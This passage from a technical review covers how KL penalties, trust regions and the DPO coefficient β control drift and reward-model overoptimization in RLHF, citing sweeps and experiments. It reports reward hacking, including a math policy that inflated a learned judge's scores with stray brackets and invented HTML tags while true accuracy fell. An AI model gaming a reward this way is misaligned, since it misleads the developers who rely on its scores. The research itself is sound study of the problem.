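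Best-of-n sampling limits divergence by construction. It draws n responses from the reference model and returns the one with the highest score. Balasundaram and Rameshwar use the known result that the divergence is at most log n, and more precisely log n − (n − 1)/n when no two responses have the same score. For n = 16, the second expression is 1.8 nats. The bound holds for every prompt and doesn't have to be estimated, but the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the divergence. Reaching 6 nats takes about 1,100 samples per prompt, and reaching 10 takes about 60,000.

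### Limits on a single update

Several methods with "trust region" or "KL constraint" in their descriptions limit the size of each update, as PPO's clipping does, and not the distance from the reference policy. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Rethinking Policy Divergence Measures in GRPO*, replace clipping with a threshold on the k3 estimator. For each token, their ATR-GRPO algorithm computes the ratio w of its new probability to its old one and applies the test

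w − 1 − log w ≤ δ

A token that fails the test stops contributing to the gradient. With δ = 0.023, the test allows ratios from 0.80 to 1.23, so a ratio can rise slightly further above 1 than it can fall below it. The β-weighted distance from the reference policy remains a separate term in the objective. DPPO, which Qi and colleagues proposed in 2026, also uses a threshold on estimated divergence from the policy that generated the data.

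Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LoGRA*, control the size of the update before applying it. Their method predicts the average per-token KL, q, that the full update would cause. Because KL grows with the square of a small step, the code can multiply the update by

α = min(α_max, √(δ/q))

to fit a budget of δ. An update with a predicted KL of four times the budget shrinks by half. The realized KL can still differ, since the prediction is a local approximation.

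The experiments used a 1.5-billion-parameter math model, with two seeds per setting, and compared accuracy after 700 to 800 steps. A budget of 0.00015 gave 71.0%, a budget that shrank during training gave 71.5%, and a fixed update size with no KL control gave 70.3%. A budget of 0.0015 gave only 63.4%. This loose limit may have done worse than no limit because α can exceed 1 when q is below the budget. The rule can then enlarge updates, so the budget works as a target. Setting α_max to 1 would make it a true upper limit.

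Like clipping, these thresholds don't bound total drift. Suppose a run makes 800 updates, each with a divergence of 0.00015 nats per token. If the updates point in unrelated directions, their divergences add up to roughly 0.12 nats per token, or 60 nats over a 500-token response. If the updates all point in the same direction, the total can be far larger, because doubling the distance quadruples the divergence.

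### Limiting the reward score

*Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz et al., 2023) places the constraint on the reward model's score. It considers rewards that combine several reward models, each useful only up to a threshold score where overoptimization begins. The method uses constrained reinforcement learning to keep each model's average score from passing its threshold. It learns a multiplier for each model, which replaces the fixed weight a developer would otherwise have to choose when adding the scores.

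One form of the method minimizes the KL divergence while holding the score at its threshold. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) re-implemented this form for comparison. With a single reward model, it gives the same family of optimal policies as a KL limit. In the earlier table for normal scores, a threshold of 3.5 corresponds to a limit of 6 nats.

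Learned weights are useful with several reward models because they adjust to correlations between the scores. Suppose two models have normally distributed scores, each with a threshold of 2 standard deviations. If the scores are uncorrelated, each needs a weight of 2 in the exponent of π*, and the divergence is 4 nats. If their correlation is 0.5, raising one score also raises the other, so weights of 1.33 are enough and the divergence is 2.7 nats. Learned weights would decrease automatically, but weights fixed at 2 would raise both scores to 3 standard deviations, well past their thresholds.

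Moskovitz and colleagues found that correlation between reward models also changes the thresholds, so a threshold measured for one reward model alone may be wrong for the combination. They report better evaluation performance with the constraints than without them. Finding the thresholds requires some measure of quality beyond the reward models, and they propose a gradient-free search to look for them during a single run.

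Dai and colleagues object that both KL penalties and score constraints keep the policy too close to the initial model, because neither depends on where the reward model is reliable. They separated responses in which the reward model's training data supported every token from the rest. The reward model agreed with a stronger gold model 76% of the time on supported responses and 58% of the time on the others. Their alternative, BSPO, lowers the estimated value of unsupported tokens and leaves the others alone. BSPO outperformed the baselines in their own tests, but in Wang, Liu and Blanchet's benchmark its best gold-reward improvement was 0.96, compared with 1.20 for plain PPO. The ranking is unsettled because each group was testing a rival's method.

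### The wrong reward in a smaller region

Wang, Liu and Blanchet object more generally that a smaller KL limit leaves a flawed reward in place. They call KL control a last-resort hedge and argue for correcting the reward.

An inequality in their paper helps to show when the objection is right. Let h be the amount by which the reward model overrates a response. For every λ > 0,

E_π h ≤ (1/λ) [KL(π ‖ π_ref) + log E_ref exp(λh)]

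If h is normally distributed under the reference policy, with mean 0 and standard deviation s, the best choice of λ gives a bound of s√(2ε) for any policy within the limit. The largest possible gain in score is σ√(2ε). Cutting the limit from 6 nats to 1.5 halves both, so the share of the gain that could be false stays the same. When errors are spread through ordinary responses, a tighter limit therefore reduces real and false improvement in the same proportion.

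Rare, large errors are different because a hard limit can keep the policy from exploiting them often. In the earlier example of a reward model with a rare flaw, about 4% of the optimal policy's responses exploit the flaw at a divergence of 3.7 nats, compared with 98% at 19.7 nats. A limit of 4 nats would prevent most of the damage and keep much of the legitimate gain even if the developer didn't know the flaw existed, whereas correcting the reward requires some idea of where it might be wrong.

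Experiments by Wang, Liu and Blanchet support both sides. Their method adds a bonus to the reward to hedge against errors in the reward model, and it uses no KL penalty. On a 0.5-billion-parameter model and over five seeds, its gold reward peaked at 1.43, compared with 1.27 for GRPO and 1.20 for PPO. Since these are peak values, the corrected reward did better even than GRPO and PPO stopped at their best points.

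The gold reward peaked at a KL divergence of 27 nats for PPO, 32 for the new method and 39 for GRPO, so a KL budget tuned for one algorithm may not suit another. The new method uses the measured KL to set the size of its bonus, on the grounds that the reward model becomes less reliable as the policy moves away. The gold reward could still fall once the policy had drifted too far, so training needs a stopping point even with a corrected reward.

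## Setting the coefficient in direct preference optimization

Penalties, controllers and hard limits all rely on a measured KL divergence, which direct preference optimization (DPO) never computes because it samples no responses during training. Its loss still contains a β, which developers often treat as the strength of a KL penalty, but lowering it can either move the policy further from the reference or leave it almost where it started.

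### Where β enters the loss

For a prompt x with a preferred response y_w and a rejected response y_l, define the margin

Δ = log [π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)] − log [π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)]

It is positive when training has raised the preferred response's probability, relative to the rejected one, above its level in the reference policy. For the optimal policy of the penalized objective, the difference in reward between the two responses is exactly βΔ, because the normalizing constant cancels. DPO puts this difference into the Bradley–Terry model, in which people prefer y_w with probability S(r_w − r_l), where S(u) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ). Fitting the labels then gives the loss

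L = −log S(βΔ)

Multiplying the margin in nats by β gives the log-odds of preference. At β = 0.1, a margin of 11 nats corresponds to a 75% preference for y_w. A DPO β is equivalent to the same β in RLHF only if the reward model's scores keep the scale they had when the reward model was trained on comparisons. If the developer divides those scores by a standard deviation of 1.66, a DPO β of 0.1 corresponds to an RLHF β of 0.06.

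The loss does not limit the probability of responses outside the dataset. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, illustrate this with three possible responses and two contradictory labels comparing the first two. The loss is lowest at Δ = 0, which fixes only the ratio between the probabilities of the first two responses. If the reference probabilities are 0.495, 0.495 and 0.01, a policy with probabilities 0.005, 0.005 and 0.99 has the same loss as the reference policy at every β, although its KL divergence from the reference policy is 4.5 nats.

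*C2-DPO* (Asadi, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows that the DPO loss also follows from an optimization problem that restricts divergence only on responses in the dataset. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) proves that a DPO policy can have infinite KL divergence when the data cover too few of the possible responses. The paper's alternative, HyPO, keeps the DPO loss but adds a KL term estimated from fresh samples. On Reddit summaries, HyPO had a higher win rate and a lower KL than DPO.

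### The two roles of β

The derivative of the loss with respect to the margin is

dL/dΔ = −β S(−βΔ)

The β in front of S scales every update. The margin Δ is zero at the start of training, so the derivative is −β/2 and halving β halves the gradient. The β inside S determines how large the margin must be before the updates fade. S(−βΔ) falls from 0.5 to 0.05 at a margin of 29 nats when β = 0.1, and at 294 nats when β = 0.01.

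Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, combines the two effects by assuming that learning on a pair effectively stops when the size of this derivative drops below a tolerance τ. The tolerance stands for gradient noise, a declining learning rate and the limited length of training. Solving for the margin gives

Δ* = (1/β) log(β/τ − 1), for β > 2τ

With τ = 0.001, for example:

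| β | Size of derivative at the start | Margin where learning stops (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.0005 | 0 |
| 0.005 | 0.0025 | 277 |
| 0.01 | 0.005 | 220 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 46 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 12 |

The margin peaks at a β of about 4.6τ, and below 2τ the policy barely moves from the reference. Kruzhilov found this pattern when training a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with plain gradient descent and five seeds. The final KL was 0.83 nats per token at β = 0.002 and 0.54 at β = 0.01, while at β = 0.0005 the policy stayed close to the reference.

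Most developers use Adam or AdamW, which largely remove the first role. These optimizers divide each step by a running estimate of the gradient's size, so a constant factor of β cancels unless the gradients are tiny. Kruzhilov estimates that, at the start of training, half the step is lost at a β of about 10⁻⁵ for one model and 7 × 10⁻⁷ for another, both far below the usual range of 0.01 to 0.2. Within that range, lowering β under AdamW should therefore allow more drift, provided training lasts long enough for the updates to start fading.

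Papers describe β in opposite ways. *β-DPO* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2024) associates low values with aggressive updates and high values with caution, while *SP^2DPO* (2026) associates high values with stronger updates and low values with tighter anchoring to the reference. Both can be right, because β S(−βΔ) increases with β while βΔ is below about 1.28 (an implied preference of 78% for y_w) and decreases above it. A larger β therefore strengthens updates on pairs the policy has not yet learned and weakens them on pairs it has.

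The distinction matters even with Adam if β varies during training. Adam cancels a factor common to all gradients, but a pair with twice the β of the others in its batch still influences the batch gradient differently. A brief rise in β also affects the updates, because Adam's running estimate of gradient size changes slowly.

### What the sweeps found

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. They used seven values of β with each of three losses: DPO, IPO (a squared loss with a fixed target margin) and SLiC (a hinge loss). GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset, at four intermediate checkpoints and after one epoch.

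Win rate rose and then fell as KL increased, much as the gold score does in online RLHF. In the 6.9-billion-parameter runs with weaker constraints, it often peaked within the first quarter of the epoch, then declined while KL kept growing. The smallest model reached higher KL values and began to deteriorate almost immediately. IPO generally ended at a lower KL for the same β and was less prone to overoptimization. A curve of the form d(a − b log d), with d = √KL, fitted the win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL.

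The best β also depends on the data. Wu and colleagues trained a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model on Anthropic's dialogue dataset, where the two responses in each pair are often similar in quality. Raising β from 0.1 to 0.5 cut the win rate from 42% to 33%. When they replaced the rejected responses with output from a small fine-tuned model, which made the two responses easier to tell apart, a higher β helped.

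*The Viscosity of Logic* (Pollanen, 2026) tested 13 values of β between 0.0005 and 0.1 on three 7-billion-parameter models. Mistral's score on logic questions was positive only at 0.008, 0.010 and 0.012 in the main run, and changing the seed could reverse the sign. Qwen's scores changed smoothly with β. Since the logic score came from three questions, Mistral's narrow peak is weak evidence for a best β near 0.01.

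Pollanen also reports that, over five seeds, Mistral scored worse on logic after 200 steps at β = 0.02 followed by 200 at 0.01 than after 200 steps at 0.01 alone. He attributes the difference to the higher β, but the first schedule was also twice as long. Separating the two explanations would require a run of 400 steps at 0.01.

Training metrics are a poor basis for choosing β. In the LLaMA-2 runs, Pollanen found a correlation of −0.91 between the DPO preference margin and the logic score. Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO's win rate had little or no relationship to its accuracy at ranking the pairs or to its loss.

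Comparing losses across different values of β is especially misleading, because the loss depends only on the product βΔ. Kruzhilov trained one model with β = 0.01 and a learning rate of 0.001, and another with β = 0.02 and half that learning rate. Their validation losses were nearly equal, but their KL divergences differed by a factor of about three, and their win rates on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark with a correction for response length, by about 14 percentage points. Kruzhilov proposes dividing the loss by β and subtracting a constant, so that its value reflects the margin itself. This doesn't change the optimum, but with plain gradient descent the learning rate has to be multiplied by β to reproduce the original updates.

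### β-DPO: one coefficient per batch

β-DPO uses a larger β for batches that the policy already separates well. For each pair i, it computes M_i = β₀Δ_i, where β₀ is a baseline coefficient, typically 0.1. It keeps a running mean M₀ of these values and sets

β = β₀ [1 + α(average M in the batch − M₀)]

with α between 0 and 1. If α is 0.6 and the batch average is 0.5 above the running mean, β rises from 0.1 to 0.13. A filter also draws 80% of the pairs in each batch for training, favoring those with M close to the running mean. This tends to remove both very easy pairs and pairs that may have the wrong label.

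GPT-4 win rates on Anthropic's dialogues show how much each part contributes:

| Method | Pythia 410M | Pythia 1.4B | Pythia 2.8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed β | 26.2% | 42.8% | 51.5% |
| Dynamic β only | 27.2% | 43.5% | 55.2% |
| Dynamic β and filter | 30.2% | 48.7% | 57.1% |

Changing β added about one point or less for the two smaller models and 3.7 points for the largest. The rest of the gain came from adding the filter. Because M₀ follows the average margin, β stays near β₀ on average, so the method still requires a good choice of β₀.

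Wu and colleagues also tried setting β separately for each pair. On a mixture with 40% easy pairs, this cut the win rate from 29% to 17%, while setting β for each batch raised it to 35%. They attribute the drop to outliers, which are especially harmful under this formula. With α = 0.6, a pair whose M is 2 below the mean gets a negative β, which reverses its label unless the code imposes a floor.

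### ε-DPO: testing a change for each pair

*KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2025) introduces ε-DPO, which adjusts β for each pair in small steps. The method considers two alternatives, β/(1 + ε) and β/(1 − ε), and estimates the policy at each one by mixing the logits of the current and reference policies. This is the approximation described earlier for testing other values of β without retraining. It requires no extra model passes because DPO already computes both sets of logits.

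The code then compares the log-probability of y_w minus that of y_l under the three policies. If the difference grows steadily as β falls, the pair gets the lower β. If it grows steadily as β rises, the pair gets the higher β. Otherwise, β stays the same. After the update, the average of the β values used in the batch becomes the new starting β.

Differentiating the mixed log-probabilities shows that, for small ε, a lower β helps when Δ exceeds the difference between the two responses' summed token-level KL. If those sums are similar, the method lowers β for pairs with a positive margin and raises it for pairs with a negative one. Successful training makes most margins positive, so β will tend to decline. If ε = 0.01 and 70% of pairs get the lower value while the rest get the higher one, β would fall to about a seventh of its initial value in 500 steps.

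Lee and colleagues note that their method adjusts β in the opposite direction from β-DPO, which lowers β on pairs with small margins. They argue that β-DPO gives confusing pairs too little weight. The derivative supports this argument for pairs with βΔ below 1.28, where a lower β means a smaller update.

| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed β, from Wu and colleagues | 21.0% | 40.4% |
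| β-DPO | 23.6% | 43.4% |
| Fixed β, from Lee and colleagues | 26.8% | 40.3% |
| ε-DPO | 35.6% | 46.4% |

ε-DPO has the larger gains, but its Mistral advantage was much smaller on Arena-Hard, another chat benchmark, at 17.2% against 16.3%. Both papers follow the same published setup, yet their fixed-β results for Mistral differ by almost six points, more than twice β-DPO's gain. Lee and colleagues took their fixed-β scores from an earlier paper, so differences in implementation could account for part of the improvement.

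Their comparison on Anthropic's dialogues is more informative because it tests four values of β from 0.01 to 0.5, using a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. The best ε-DPO run beat the best fixed-β run. Comparing ε-DPO with a run that lowers β on a preset schedule, with the same average decline, would show whether choosing β for individual pairs caused the improvement.

### DualLoop-DPO: aiming at a KL target

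Chai (2026), in *Adaptive KL Control for Direct Preference Optimization in Instruction-Following LLMs*, adds a controller like those used in online training. DualLoop-DPO starts with a base coefficient of 0.1. A fast loop multiplies it by 1 + 4H, where H measures the entropy of the current batch, so uncertain batches get a larger β. A slow loop smooths the measured KL and updates the base coefficient by

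β ← β exp[0.01 × (smoothed KL − 0.04)/0.04]

The adaptive rule leaves the base coefficient β unchanged when KL is within 10% of the 0.04 target, and it keeps β between 0.05 and 2. At zero KL, β falls by 1% per step and reaches its floor after 69 steps. At twice the target, β rises by 1% per step.

The slow loop may adjust β in the wrong direction. Chai writes that a high β causes excessive drift, but the loop raises β when drift is excessive. Raising β weakens the updates only for pairs with βΔ above 1.28, which at β = 0.1 means a margin of about 13 nats. Short training may leave most pairs below that level, where a higher β strengthens the updates. Chai also doesn't explain how KL is estimated. If the estimate uses responses from the dataset, it can miss drift in the responses the policy generates.

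DualLoop-DPO won 86% of comparisons with the best fixed β on 200 prompts, as judged by two language models. It also won about 78% against both β-DPO and ε-DPO, although its win rate was 91% with one judge and 64% with the other. These results come from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained on about 300 pairs for 120 steps with one seed, so the confidence intervals do not include variation between training runs.

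The comparison with a fixed β has two further problems. First, the sweep covered only 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2, and the highest worked best, so a larger value might have done better. Second, the fixed-β model beat the untrained model in 84% to 92% of comparisons on 50 prompts, and DualLoop-DPO beat it in 87% on 200 prompts. Two models with such similar records would normally be close to even against each other, but the reported split was 86% to 14%. On a safety test, judges preferred the untrained model to DualLoop-DPO about 70% of the time. These results do not justify replacing a tuned fixed coefficient with this controller.

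### Choosing a value

With AdamW, a reasonable first sweep of the coefficient runs from 0.01 to 0.5, with 0.1 in the middle. Each run needs several checkpoints in the first epoch, since the best one may come early. The developer can compare checkpoints on held-out quality and KL, as in a sweep for online training, but has to sample responses just for this comparison. If the checkpoint with the best quality diverges too much from the reference model, HyPO or online training can control KL directly.

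The sweep can also reveal pairs that a given β is unlikely to correct. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the optimal policy may still prefer the rejected response if the reference policy favors it strongly enough. Suppose the reference policy gives the rejected response a log-probability 15 nats higher than the preferred one, and the true reward difference is 1. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy shifts this gap by 10 nats, so the rejected response still leads by 5. At β = 0.05, it shifts the gap by 20 nats, and the preferred response leads by 5.

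The optimal RLHF policy also prefers the rejected response here, although Yang and colleagues present this as a case where DPO and RLHF stop being equivalent. Gaps this large can arise just because the preferred response is longer, since every extra token lowers its total log-probability. Lowering β for the whole dataset to reverse these gaps would also permit more drift on every other pair, so the developer should first check whether the affected pairs matter for the quality of sampled responses.

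## How much the setting changes results

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on grade-school math with and without a KL penalty of β = 0.05. When a small language model judged the answers, the run with the penalty ended at 55.5% accuracy and the run without it at 1.9%. When a program checked the answers, the two runs ended within half a percentage point of each other. Results vary just as widely across other experiments. In some, the penalty had no benefit beyond that of stopping training earlier, and in others it slowed learning or failed to prevent a collapse. The results vary partly because of differences in the rewards and partly because of differences in what each comparison held constant.

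### Equal training, equal KL or the best checkpoint

Suppose two runs each last 2,000 updates, one with no KL penalty and one with β = 0.05. The unpenalized run ends at a KL of 80 nats, the penalized run ends at 15, and the penalized policy writes better summaries. A developer who plans to train for 2,000 updates and keep the last checkpoint should use the penalty. But the comparison doesn't show that the penalty improved learning, because the unpenalized run may have produced an equally good policy when it passed 15 nats, perhaps around update 600.

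Plotting quality against KL for every checkpoint distinguishes these possibilities. If the curves for different values of β overlap, β only determines how far along the curve a run goes. If one curve is higher, that setting gets more quality from the same divergence. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) uses such a plot to compare a new algorithm with PPO on Reddit summaries and Anthropic's dialogues, varying the coefficient to reach a range of final divergences. The curves were so close that the differences looked mostly like noise. However, the plot measures quality by the reward model's score, so it can't reveal overoptimization.

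Developers who save checkpoints often care more about the best one than the last. Comparing the best checkpoint from each run shows whether a penalty raises the quality they can reach, if their held-out measure is good enough to find that checkpoint.

Comparing results at equal KL is fair for different values of β within one algorithm, but not for very different algorithms. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* reports that reinforcement learning produces far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling for the same amount of optimization. Some changes to a policy increase KL without affecting the proxy or gold reward.

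### InstructGPT and the early-stopping result

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports the best-known sweep, which compares runs after training without matching their KL. Labelers rated the outputs of InstructGPT policies on a scale from 1 to 7. Ratings were poor at β = 0 and β = 2, and highest at around 0.01 to 0.02. The paper doesn't report the model size or the number of runs for this sweep, so a difference between 0.01 and 0.02 could be noise.

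The best coefficient also depends on whether pretraining data is mixed into training. In these runs, the developers added gradients from pretraining data, which pull the policy toward ordinary text and so partly serve the same purpose as the penalty. Every PPO run without these gradients diverged at learning rates above about 8 × 10⁻⁶, while runs with them were less sensitive to the learning rate. A project that leaves out the pretraining data may need a larger coefficient than these runs did.

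In a separate sweep in the same paper, the developers tested whether a stronger penalty could preserve abilities that PPO had damaged. On DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark, the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 scored 35.3 with a few examples in the prompt, and its PPO version without pretraining gradients scored 27.8. The developers raised β as far as 2, a hundred times their default, on a 1.3-billion-parameter model and measured divergence from the original pretrained model. Scores on DROP and SQuAD, another reading test, still didn't recover, and the reward on validation prompts fell sharply. Mixing in pretraining gradients did restore the benchmark scores. The stronger penalty probably failed because it acts only on responses to the training prompts, which looked little like the benchmarks.

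*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* compares penalties at equal KL and finds less benefit from them. The experiment used PPO with a policy and a reward model of 1.2 billion parameters each. The curves of gold reward against KL overlapped for all the penalties tested. A stronger penalty made the divergence level off sooner, but an unpenalized run had the same gold reward at that divergence, so the penalty was equivalent to early stopping in this setting.

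At equal KL, penalized policies scored higher on the reward model they were trained against, which widened the gap between proxy and gold reward. The higher proxy score is expected, because some of the divergence in unpenalized runs does not raise proxy reward. Surprisingly, gold reward did not measurably increase with it. If the reward model's errors were independent, normally distributed noise with the same variance as the true reward, half of any extra proxy reward would be a gain in true reward.

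The authors warn that this result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters. They also note that PPO's limits on each update slow the growth of KL even when β is zero, and they don't know why these indirect limits seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit penalty. An algorithm without them might behave differently.

Their fitted curve gives a rough estimate of what a badly chosen KL costs. For reinforcement learning, the gain in gold reward follows the same form that fitted the DPO win rates:

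R(d) = d(a − b log d), where d = √KL

It peaks at d* = exp(a/b − 1). Writing u = d/d*, the share of the best possible gain that a run keeps is

R(d)/R(d*) = u(1 − log u)

The constants a and b cancel, so the same shares apply to any reward model that the curve fits. The middle column below converts KL to β, assuming that scores are normally distributed and the policy reaches its optimum. Under these assumptions, KL is proportional to 1/β².

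| KL relative to the best KL | β relative to the best β | Share of the best gain kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1/16 | 4 | 60% |
| 1/4 | 2 | 85% |
| 1/2 | 1.4 | 95% |
| 2 | 0.71 | 92% |
| 4 | 0.5 | 61% |
| 7.4 | 0.37 | 0% |
| 16 | 0.25 | −155% |

Setting β to twice its best value reduces the gain by 15%, and setting it to half its best value reduces the gain by 39%. At a quarter of the best value, the policy is much worse than before training. Real runs at small β are less sensitive than the table suggests because they usually stop before reaching the optimum, but this no longer holds if someone later trains for longer with the same β.

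### Recent sweeps with learned rewards

Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tuned β over 0, 0.001, 0.005, 0.01, 0.1 and 0.2. They trained policies to summarize Reddit posts with Dr.GRPO, a version of GRPO that doesn't divide advantages by the group's standard deviation. They used an 8-billion-parameter gold reward model to label the training comparisons and to evaluate the policies' summaries against human-written ones.

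For the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, β = 0.01 was chosen. Over three seeds, the win rate rose from 15.7% before reinforcement learning to 55.8% at the best checkpoint, then fell to 21.0% by the end of 2,000 steps. Keeping the best checkpoint instead of the last one therefore raised the win rate by about 35 points. At β = 0.001 the gold reward collapsed, while larger penalties kept the KL lower but reduced the improvement.

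The gold reward at β = 0.01 peaked at a KL divergence of about 100 nats. If the reward model's scores were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the optimal policy would be at that divergence with a β of about 0.07, but at 5,000 nats with a β of 0.01. The grid had no values between 0.01 and 0.1, so it may have skipped the coefficients most likely to keep the policy near the peak gold reward.

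Ackermann and colleagues searched that gap, trying six values of β from 0.03 to 0.08 on the same task, also with a 1-billion-parameter Pythia policy and Dr.GRPO. Their tuned policy won 62.2% of comparisons. Either the larger β or a better reward model could account for the difference, because they trained their reward model on about 278,000 comparisons, against 116,000 in the other project. When Ono and colleagues increased their own data fivefold and tuned β again, the final win rate rose from 21% to 63%, though with a single seed. Training with β = 0.06 on the smaller dataset would help to separate the two explanations.

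Ono and colleagues were mainly testing SignCert-PO, a method that gives less weight to a response if a small change in the reward model would flip the sign of the response's advantage. At β = 0.01, its final win rate was 60.0%, compared with 21.0% for ordinary Dr.GRPO. SignCert-PO still needed the penalty, because it also collapsed at β = 0.001. But it reached a higher gold reward with much less divergence, which changing β alone did not achieve in these runs.

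Ackermann and colleagues also tested whether the penalty works better than early stopping. They trained Qwen2.5 models on AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, and stopped each run early according to its win rate during training. GPT-4.1 Nano supplied the preference labels and judged the final responses.

| Qwen2.5 model | Before RL | No penalty | Tuned KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 12.8% | 12.8% | 16.9% |
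| 1.5B | 20.6% | 21.7% | 27.6% |
| 3B | 26.3% | 44.2% | 52.8% |

The penalty added 4 to 9 points at every model size, whereas the last two columns should match if it were equivalent to early stopping. Tuning explains some of the difference, since the penalized result is the best of five coefficients for the two smaller models and of two for the largest. The early-stopping rule may also have missed the peak more often in the unpenalized runs, where quality can rise and fall quickly.

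The newer result may also differ from the earlier one because the algorithms were different. Ackermann and colleagues made only one update per batch, so the clipping that slows a policy during repeated PPO updates had no effect. Without clipping to limit individual updates, a penalty toward the reference policy may affect which changes the policy learns as well as how far it moves from the reference. Nobody has run both algorithms on the same task to check this. For now, the newer result is a good reason to keep the penalty even when checkpoints are available.

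Two runs with the same optimal policy can still produce policies of different quality. Ackermann and colleagues replaced the reference policy with the current policy every 200 steps. In theory, k rounds of training with coefficient β have the same optimum as one round with β/k, because each round multiplies the reference probabilities by another factor of exp(r/β). They compared resets at β = 0.3 with a fixed reference at β = 0.06, which should have the same optimum after five rounds. The proxy rewards were similar after 1,200 steps, but the gold reward was significantly higher with resets.

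Resets raised the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model's win rate from 62.2% to 78.1% and clearly helped two of the three other models tested. The proposed explanation is that, late in each round, the policy settles into a region where small changes to its weights barely affect the reward, and the reward model tends to be more accurate there. No fixed β did as well as resets. Dividing β by the round number while keeping the original reference clearly beat a constant β and closed part of the gap. This is more direct evidence for decaying an ordinary KL penalty than the decaying schedules in published recipes, although it comes from one model on one task.

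A KL divergence that works for one model may also be too high for another. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) compares the usual KL penalty with an entropy bonus that doesn't use a reference policy. With the entropy bonus, Pythia models with 1 and 6.9 billion parameters drifted steadily without collapsing immediately, but the 2.8-billion-parameter model overoptimized severely at similar divergences. Well-tuned KL penalties kept policies close to the reference, though the results were sensitive to the coefficient.

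*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* reports, by contrast, that policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their highest gold reward at almost the same KL. Both policies were trained against the same reward model, so the finding supports reusing a KL budget across policy sizes only when the reward model stays the same.

### The same penalty with a checker and with a judge

Ackermann and colleagues come closest to isolating the effect of reward type in their math experiments. They trained two Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. In one condition, a program compared the final answer with the correct one. In the other, a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored the response from 1 to 5, given the problem and the correct answer, and the training code rescaled the score to the program's range of 0 to 2. Both conditions used the same formatting rewards. The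 coefficient was 0.05, carried over from the summarization and instruction experiments without further tuning.

| Test accuracy | Checker, 0.5B | Checker, 1.5B | Judge, 0.5B | Judge, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No penalty | 52.1% | 72.9% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| β = 0.05 | 44.2% | 72.4% | 24.2% | 55.5% |

The 0.5B figures are averages over three seeds, and the 1.5B figures come from single runs. Without a penalty, the judge's scores kept rising after true accuracy had peaked, because the policy had learned to inflate them by adding stray brackets and invented HTML tags. The checker was much less open to this, since formatting doesn't make a wrong answer correct.

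With the checker, the penalty lowered the smaller model's score by 8 points. The penalized objective doesn't explain this loss. A correct answer earned a reward of 2, which at β = 0.05 offsets the penalty for 40 nats of divergence, and raising the chance of success from 3% to 100% takes only 3.5 nats. The penalized policy therefore ended well short of its optimum.

Most likely, the penalty slowed learning and the run ended too soon. The penalty discourages drift from the reference on every token, including many unrelated to whether the answer is right, and a small network can't always change one behavior without disturbing others. A longer run or a smaller coefficient would test this explanation. Without either, the experiment shows that 0.05 was a poor setting for that model and run length, but not that every KL penalty hurts when a program checks the answers.

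Others have trained successfully without a KL penalty. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* cites two projects from 2025, one using PPO with rule-based rewards and the other a variant of GRPO for long reasoning. The developers of the GRPO variant argued that a large divergence from the initial model is acceptable when it supports better reasoning. These successes show that the penalty isn't necessary for such tasks, but not how much a small one would have hurt performance.

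An apparent counterexample comes from *Target Policy Optimization*, where setting β to zero made GRPO collapse on tasks that gave a reward only at the end, with errors increasing as training went on. But that penalty measured distance from the policy that had generated the batch. The collapse is therefore a reason to limit individual updates, but it doesn't show whether the policy also needs to stay near its starting point.

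### Why the experiments disagree

**Reward type** explains the largest differences. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, replacing the checker with a judge changed the penalty's effect from about zero to more than 50 points at the same coefficient. How easily the policy can exploit the reward matters more than whether the reward is learned or rule-based. Learned rewards range from fragile to fairly robust, as the effect of extra comparison data on the Pythia win rate shows. Rule-based rewards can also be exploited when they combine several goals. Without regularization, the smaller GSM8K policy over-optimized the formatting rewards, which were easier to earn than the reward for correct answers.

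Reward scale accounts for some differences between published coefficients, but probably not the largest ones. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) reports training small models under 13 settings, with 70 runs for each. One setting added a KL penalty of β = 1, another divided advantages by the standard deviation of the group (a set of attempts at the same problem), and a third did both. Runs with both changes needed about as many successful groups as runs with neither.

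Rescaling would produce this kind of cancellation if the KL term is in the loss, because the division then strengthens the reward signal but not the penalty. A team that removes the division but keeps the same coefficient makes the penalty much stronger relative to the reward signal on hard problems.

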